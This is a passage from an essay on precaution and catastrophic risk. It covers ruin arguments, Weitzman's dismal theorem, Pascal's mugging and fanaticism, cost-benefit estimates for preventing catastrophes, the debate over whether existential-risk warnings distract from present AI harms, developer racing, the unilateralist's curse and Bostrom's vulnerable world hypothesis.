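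Sunstein's paper also gives a reason to be cautious about maximin. Gardiner had applied it to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster to nuclear power. Sunstein admires both arguments but says these examples now look "badly out of date".

### Taleb's ruin argument

Taleb is a former trader known for his writing on rare and extreme events. He and his coauthors think cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method for some dangers, even when people know the probabilities. They start from what insurers call ruin, a loss from which one can never recover.

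If each exposure to a danger carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 100 exposures, 63% for 10,000 and 99% for 46,000. Each exposure looks reasonable on its own, and surviving one makes the next look reasonable too. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They add that a harm lasting forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

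They apply this only to harms that can spread worldwide and that have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme cases are not vanishingly rare. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs ten times the average, while wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people. When a danger has fat tails, a single event can do more harm than all the others combined.

Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power only if it were used on a very large scale. A meltdown can do great damage, but the damage is mostly local and scientists have studied it extensively, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works at smaller scales.

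They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, however, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody can then recall the altered genes. Almost everyone also eats these crops. By 2014 about 90% of American corn was genetically modified. In traditional farming, a harmful variety tends to die out where it arose, but companies can plant an engineered variety across whole continents before anyone notices a problem.

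Giovanni Tagliabue, a philosopher of the life sciences, answers in *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that "genetically modified" describes a set of methods, not a kind of danger. Breeders have produced potatoes without a certain type of starch both by inserting DNA and by causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals. Taleb's rule would restrict only the potatoes made by inserting DNA. Ordinary breeding also produced the Lenape potato, which turned out to be highly toxic. Tagliabue wants regulators to test every new variety, whatever method produced it.

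The risk writer David Ropeik accepts the logic of avoiding ruin, but in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* he finds no evidence that genetically modified crops could cause it. Taleb and colleagues would answer that evidence of ruin always comes too late. That is true of every imaginable disaster, so they still need a reason to suspect these crops in particular. Crossbreeding could spread a gene, but that doesn't explain how the gene could end civilization.

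The ruin argument's arithmetic is right, but ruin becomes certain only if exposures continue forever and the risk does not fall fast enough. A hundred exposures carry a combined risk of 1%, which may be worth taking. Refusing every new technology does not guarantee survival either, because a society could still be destroyed by the nuclear weapons it already has.

Another problem with treating ruin as infinitely bad is that no benefit could then justify even the smallest chance of it. A blogger at the New England Skeptical Society (2014) imagines an experiment that could bring cheap, clean power but has a trillion-to-one chance of making a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would run the experiment. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is only $80,000. Taleb and colleagues also seem to accept very small risks in practice. They write that a rise in the probability of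 ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome", which could not be true if the harm were infinite. So they also ignore probabilities below some level, but they don't say what that level is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change using standard economics. According to *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), Weitzman reviewed 22 climate studies in 2009 and saw a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. His *dismal theorem* shows that with fat-tailed uncertainty of this kind, the expected loss can be infinite.

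Suppose disasters come in levels, where level n has probability pₙ and costs Lₙ units of well-being. Then

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Suppose the first level of disaster causes a loss of 100 units and has a 1% chance, so it adds 1 unit to the expected loss, and each further level is ten times as bad. If each is also a hundred times less likely than the one before, the terms are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the expected loss is about 1.1 units. But if each is only ten times less likely, every term is 1 and the sum grows without limit, because the worst and least likely disasters add as much to it as the milder ones.

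William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that such a catastrophe would require three unlikely things at once: an extremely sensitive climate, extremely high damage from warming, and governments that ignored the warning signs. According to Rheinberger and Treich, other economists questioned Weitzman's formula for well-being, in which well-being can fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Yet people accept small risks of death in exchange for money, so they don't treat even their own death as infinitely bad.

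If there is a limit to how bad a disaster can be, the sum is finite. Suppose no disaster can cause a loss of more than a million units. Then only five levels are possible, and the expected loss is 5 units. If the true limit is a billion, there are eight levels and the expected loss is 8 units. So in this example, even a thousandfold error about how bad extinction would be changes the expected loss only modestly. But the possibility of extreme disasters still raises the expected loss to several times that of the first level alone.

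Rendall compares Weitzman's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than any finite cost. One standard objection is that a different god might punish those believers. Infinite losses from climate change would raise the same problem. Manson suggested that cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. If that loss were infinite too, cutting emissions and not cutting them would be equally bad.

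Rendall argues that Weitzman meant a very large loss, not a literally infinite one, and that the argument for cutting emissions therefore still holds. When losses are finite, their probabilities matter, and high emissions are much more likely to cause a catastrophe than emission cuts are.

Weitzman's own comparison was with fire insurance. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance that your house burns down at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think the first is right with 60% probability. A policy that would pay $500,000 is then worth

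(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230 a year,

so you should buy it if it costs $200. The adviser you trust less accounts for $200 of that $230. In the same way, someone who thinks the AI skeptics are probably right may still have good reason to pay for precautions, in case the worried group is right.

### Which versions call for a ban?

Turner and Hartzell list four kinds of precaution against a risky activity: not doing it, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and preparing to repair it. Only the first is a ban. The weak version of the principle calls for cost-effective measures, which will usually be of the other three kinds, so it supports regulated development. Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm supports staged tests, or a conditional moratorium while researchers learn more. If losses are assumed to be finite, Weitzman's theorem is a reason to spend heavily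 on safety, but it doesn't determine what to spend the money on.

The effect of the strong version depends on what counts as proof of safety. If developers have to convince a competent regulator, it amounts to licensing, which governments already use for drugs and reactors. If they have to rule out all harm, it bans nearly everything. The rule from Taleb and colleagues comes closest to a ban on any technology that could do worldwide harm, because it requires near-certainty of safety, which is hard to get for something new. But they would accept changing a project so that ruin is no longer possible, for example by keeping any damage local.

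Maximin, with Gardiner's conditions, supports a ban on creating mirror life. Nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst case is unacceptable, the biologists who know the work best find the threat realistic, and the ban would give up few known benefits. The condition about gains fails for anyone who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases. Someone who thinks today's AI already provides most of the benefits could say the condition holds and use the same rule to defend a ban on advanced AI.

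## Should unlikely catastrophes take priority over likelier harms?

Even a well-chosen precaution uses money and attention that could have gone to reducing harms people already suffer. Malaria and car accidents will certainly kill people next year, while an engineered plague probably won't, so there needs to be a reason to give the plague high priority.

### The case for priority

One reason to prioritize unlikely catastrophes is the expected number of deaths. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected 80 million deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

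The calculation covers only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%, which is 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each person's risk of dying in one is about 1% per decade.

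Another reason to prioritize unlikely catastrophes is that they could prevent future generations from being born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

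Markets and voters also neglect these risks. Someone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden personally but gets a tiny fraction of the benefit, and few politicians win votes for preventing a disaster. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the most extreme threats. The Covid-19 pandemic then cost the country an estimated $16 trillion.

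The case for giving an unlikely catastrophe priority is stronger when the risk has been neglected, because the first precautions usually do the most good. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratory practices that halve the chance of an outbreak lower the total to 0.5%. A network that tests sewage for new germs, and halves the chance that an outbreak destroys civilization, then lowers it to 0.25%. The network removes 0.25 percentage points of risk after the laboratory reforms, but would have removed 0.5 without them.

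### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also lead to absurd decisions. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magical powers to save 10²⁰ lives. You think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the stranger is telling the truth. The expected number of lives saved is still 10²⁰ / 10¹⁵, or 100,000, so a person who maximizes expected value would hand over the money. If you lower the probability to one in 10³⁰, the stranger can raise the promise to 10³⁵ lives and get the same result.

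You could answer that bigger promises are harder to believe. The stranger gains nothing by promising more if your confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. But it is hard to be sure that it always does, and one exception would be enough for the stranger to win.

*Fanaticism* means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh a large and certain good. Critics accuse people who prioritize preventing extinction of this mistake. If humanity could have 10³⁰ descendants, even a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive.

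### The devil's trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good deal, so the person accepts. The devil then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

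| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

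- *Recklessness* means accepting the whole series, and in general giving up any sure good for a minute chance of something large enough. This is essentially fanaticism.
- *Timidity* means refusing one of the trades, however much the devil adds to the prize, to avoid a tiny loss of probability.
- *Non-transitivity* means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the original.

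Someone with non-transitive preferences might prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. If they started with A, they would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with A again and less money.

Timidity conflicts with other judgments that are hard to give up, even though it sounds like common sense. Under a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose the first gamble is changed to give a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. It now saves ten times as many people in nearly every case where it saves anyone, and one fewer in the rest, so it is surely better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. Each change was an improvement, yet under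 the timid theory the final gamble is no better than the original.

The simplest timid theory puts a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is very close to that ceiling, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The theory implies that you should give up the chance of the longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

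A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes distant events matter in strange ways, because saving people today is worth less the better history has gone so far. A government deciding whether to fund a vaccine would then have a reason to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the consequences of rejecting it so severe. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making vast numbers of blissful future lives possible. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the research is the better choice if the number of lives is large enough. Anyone who disagrees, he argues, must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their ranking of options depend on remote events, such as those in ancient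 Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends the premises of the Egyptian argument against critics.

Recklessness also has serious problems. The St. Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Yet every prize is finite, so a reckless person would trade any prize they won, however large, for another try. Beckstead and Thomas also show, under weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, and so would care about little except infinite rewards. They do not claim to have a satisfactory theory, and nobody else has found one that avoids every problem they list.

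### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people instinctively treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed doing this in 1714, and Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) as an answer to Pascal's mugging.

There is no agreed threshold. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an account of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, the Count of Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 and the Marquis de Condorcet 1 in 144,768. Monton considers the threshold "subjective within reason".

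A deeper problem is that anyone can split a large risk into small ones. If the chance of a civilization-ending plague is 1% this century, the chance on any given day is about 1 in 3.7 million. That is below both thresholds, so someone who looked at one day at a time would ignore the whole 1%. A company could similarly describe one dangerous program as 10,000 separate experiments, each with a one-in-a-million risk. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that the method cannot avoid depending on how people divide up the possibilities.

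The same thing happens with driving. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car at about 1 in 100. For someone who makes 50,000 trips, that is 1 in 5 million per trip. Someone who ignored that small risk on every trip would never wear a seat belt.

*Tail discounting* avoids the splitting problem by ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small amount of probability at each end. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, all the ways a plague could end civilization are grouped at the worst end of the ranking. Their combined probability is 1%, so nearly all of them still count, however finely anyone divides them.

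Ignoring small probabilities may be sensible in practice, but there is not yet a consistent theory of how to do it. Tail discounting treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives as no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen adds that someone who follows this method can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either still gives fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences.

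### Why the objection applies at 10⁻¹⁵ but not at 1%

A policymaker does not need to solve the paradox when the probabilities are large enough. The table uses a value of $10 million for each of the 8 billion people now alive and excludes future generations.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Most the world should pay to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | $800 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $80 billion |
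| 1 in 50 billion | 0.16 | $1.6 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 | $80 |

The top figure is more than the world could pay, but it still shows that the case for acting on a 1% risk doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future people, and people already buy fire insurance against much smaller risks.

If the risk is one in 10¹⁵, removing it is worth $80 to the whole world. Giving it priority over malaria makes sense only if vastly more is at stake than the lives of everyone alive today, as in the mugger's argument. Kent's strictest limit for particle colliders, 10⁻²² a year, comes close to that argument, because the case for giving up a useful experiment over a risk that small would rest almost entirely on the lives of people not yet born.

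The boundary is somewhere in between, and people disagree about where. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is reasonable, but denies that this justifies unlimited sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit. Drivers who wear seat belts may be thinking of their lifetime risk rather than the risk of a single trip.

Who is acting also matters, because one person may have very little chance of making a difference to even a large risk. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A donor who gives $1,000 of that money lowers the chance by about 1 in 100 billion. She argues that people should consider what they can achieve together. Voting raises the same problem, since one vote almost never decides an election, though millions together do. The problem hardly arises for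 a government that controls the whole budget.

### Does a dangerous future lower the stakes?

Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning but thinks many people exaggerate the benefit of preventing extinction. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that humanity would also have to survive every later danger for that benefit to be as large as they claim.

Let r be the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The expected value of the future is then

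v × (1 − r) + v × (1 − r)² + v × (1 − r)³ + … = v × (1 − r)/r.

If the risk r is 20% per century, the expected future is four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would extend it to five. If r were 0.1%, the same change would extend it from 999 centuries to 1,000, so the gain is exactly one century in both cases.

In the usual calculation, humanity would otherwise last a million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or 10,000 years. But if every century carries a 20% risk, the same cut is worth only 0.01/0.20 of a century, or five years, which is 2,000 times less.

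Assuming that future centuries will be better than this one strengthens the case for reducing catastrophic risk, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and under quadratic growth, a hundred times.

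| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

People who think extinction is likely have a weaker case that the stakes are enormous than people who think it is unlikely, unless they also expect the danger to pass soon. If the risk were 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterward, removing a tenth of this century's risk would add about 160 centuries to humanity's expected future. This is why the dispute over whether we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon end, matters so much. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that correcting three common errors may lower the value of reducing existential risks enough to threaten the case for giving them priority.

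*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that nobody knows how dangerous the future will be, and that it would be overconfident to think humanity is almost certain to die out early. This uncertainty restores much of the value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds five expected years of human survival in the dangerous future and about 10,000 in the safe one. The average is about 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely but safe future. A 10% chance is too large for this reasoning to be called fanatical, though people who put the chance of a safe future at one in a billion would face the problem of Pascal's mugging again.

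Preventing a catastrophe can still be very valuable under Thorstad's result, since five more years of human existence at today's population would amount to 40 billion years of life. His argument most weakens the case for projects that reduce risk by a tiny amount. In his model without growth, removing one trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and helping several people out of poverty may well do more good. He accepts that some precautions may be so cheap and effective that their benefits to people alive today would justify them.

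### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley try to show that many such precautions exist. They consider a package for the United States that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors water for new germs, measures to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.

Shulman and Thornley assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays at the start and gets the benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces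 the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

Under assumptions they find more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The package would cost about 0.13% of American output a year, far less than the 8.1% average in Jones's simulations of AI safety spending.

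The weakest number is the reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley judge plausible but do not calculate. In the cautious version, the package fails the test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley start from a risk of 1.85% per decade, so a reduction of 0.1 points would remove only about a twentieth of it. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same reduction would remove more than half of it, which is much harder to believe. Their starting figure could be wrong by that much, since estimates vary widely. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by then, which also includes a permanent collapse of civilization, at 1 in 6.

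The pandemic measures can be justified without such guesses. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has struck about once a century. If each one costs the United States $16 trillion, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. They would then also protect against an unprecedented plague at little extra cost.

Cost-benefit analysis also limits precaution. A government that followed it would not fund isolated underground colonies meant to restart civilization, or pay large numbers of scientists to leave any field with a minute risk. Shulman and Thornley think that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might have to do both, and that voters would remove it. They prefer to count future people only as far as citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If each American were willing to pay $5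 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people might survive a catastrophe.

The same test limits regulation, because very cautious rules would deny people medicines and other goods. Shulman and Thornley count these losses as a burden on the present generation.

Whether the package deserves priority depends on what else the money could do. It costs $400 billion and would save an expected 181,500 American lives, or about $2.2 million per life, which is better value than a road safety rule that costs $7 million per life. Counting everyone in the world, it would save an expected 5 million lives at $80,000 each. That is still 40 times the $2,000 that Dyson's Wager uses as the cost of preventing a malaria death. A donor who cared only about people now alive, and could actually save them for $2,000 each, should therefore fund malaria prevention. A government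 that already spends millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens has much less reason to neglect catastrophes.

Money for preventing catastrophes also has to be divided among them. Humanity survives only if it survives every danger, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of ending civilization and another has a 2% chance. The chance of surviving both is 78.4%. Cutting the larger danger by one percentage point raises that chance to 79.4%, while cutting the smaller by one point raises it to 79.2%. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths worked out the best way to divide resources in such problems and found that people often don't choose it.

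### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Attention may be scarcer than money. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from AI ethics researchers, who work on harms that AI companies are already causing and thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks. A *Nature* editorial that year, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

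According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The article itself objects that wealthy countries have decided which danger is most important, and it cites misinformation that did harm in Kenya before today's chatbots existed.

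The objection assumes that talking about extinction causes people to neglect other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the steps this would require. Critics say, for example, that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment in AI, which draws effort away from reducing present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings, and more investment need not mean less work on AI bias. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

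In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They assigned people to read five news headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

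The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings, compared with reading no headlines. All the experiments took place in 2024. The participants were American, except for half of those in May, who were British.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
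| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about anything else. The only sign that they distracted people from other concerns was the 0.42-point fall in May. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they tested, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In every group in June, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

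This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines crowd ordinary worries out of people's minds. But a participant can give two dangers the highest rating, while a legislature has to divide its time between them. If a committee has 20 days for AI and spends 15 of them on extinction, it has five left for everything else, however concerned its members remain about bias. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article's main results cover only the ratings.

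*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether concern about catastrophic AI risks diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Testing for diversion would require comparing budgets and laws with what governments would have done without that concern. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic AI risks, but this is evidence of diversion only if their legislators would otherwise have done more about present harms.

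The public seems to respond more to warnings about present harms than to warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners against extinction may therefore gain more by talking about present harms than by drawing attention away from them.

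The two kinds of harm also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make later catastrophes more likely. Misinformation that destroys trust in health officials, for example, would make an engineered plague harder to stop. Incident reports and independent audits can help with both.

Some measures address only unlikely catastrophes, such as limits on virus research, or only likelier harms, such as rules against biased hiring software. Bristow and his coauthors suggest that institutions give different concerns to different teams, which works if there is money for both. Precautions against catastrophe compete most with work on present harms when they need a large budget or many expert regulators, as licensing advanced AI would. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would take little time or money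 away from that work, since few laboratories would need inspecting.

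## Can limits hold when rivals compete, and who gains power from them?

A ban on mirror bacteria protects people only if every laboratory in the world obeys it, because one escape could cause a catastrophe. Few people have much to gain by breaking that ban, but with a more profitable technology, a developer who holds back may lose the lead to a less careful one.

### Why one careful developer may not be enough

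In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not. They might have tested the bomb anyway to keep Nazi Germany from being the only country with one.

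The same reasoning could lead a careful AI company to hurry. Suppose it can launch a system today with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or spend two more years on safety and cut the risk to 1%. A careless rival would launch with a 10% risk, and only the first launch matters. If there is a 60% chance that the rival launches during those two years, waiting carries a total risk of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. The company should launch now, even if it cares only about safety. Waiting is safer only if the rival's chance of launching first is below about 44%. A rule that made both companies wait until they had cut the risk to 1% would be safer than either choice.

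Fear of a rival can drive a developer forward even when the rival isn't racing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first told nobody that an atomic bomb might be possible, then told colleagues in Britain because he feared a German one. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, according to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Inspections that prove a rival has no secret project can therefore make everyone safer without improving the technology.

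### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who want only what is best for everyone can go ahead too often, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If N actors judge a harmful project independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

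If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On average nine of the ten judge correctly, but the project will probably happen anyway, because one actor is enough to carry it out.

The actors in this model are unselfish, and each estimates the project's value with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. If the typical error is one unit and the project would really do one unit of harm, a single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly proceeding. With four actors the chance that someone does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Auctions have a similar problem. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

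Bostrom and his coauthors give rabbits in Australia as one example. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have released wild rabbits there. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten actors make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same study, they would all be right or all wrong, and the chance that someone proceeded would stay at 10%. Real developers share some evidence and habits of thought, so the true figure is probably in between.

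The actors can reduce the danger by sharing their assessments, or by requiring a higher estimated value when many others could also start the project. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two actors, each should require at least 0.54 units, and with four, at least one unit. They could also vote, though this helps only if the losing side accepts the result. If ten actors each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that six or more wrongly approve is only about 1 in 7,000.

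Giving every actor a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of ten governments can block a beneficial project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. An international agency that needed unanimous consent to license a technology would therefore tend to be too strict.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support restraining people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has usually helped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars used to be so deferential that a push toward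 independence did them good. The historical record also contains only acts that humanity survived. That record is a good reason to protect people who leak documents, but a much weaker reason to let any laboratory release a microbe that could spread worldwide.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which he attributes to luck.

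His example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have rediscovered the method, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

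The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, which describes the world today, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Civilization counts as devastated if at least 15% of humanity dies, which would now be 1.2 billion people, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

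Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons | A few individuals who want mass destruction | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Nuclear weapons that let a country safely strike first | A few governments that each fear the other will strike | An authority that can make governments disarm |
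| Much worse global warming | Millions of people who each do a little damage | An authority that can make every country cut emissions |
| A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Scientists who misjudge the danger | More caution by everyone able to run it |

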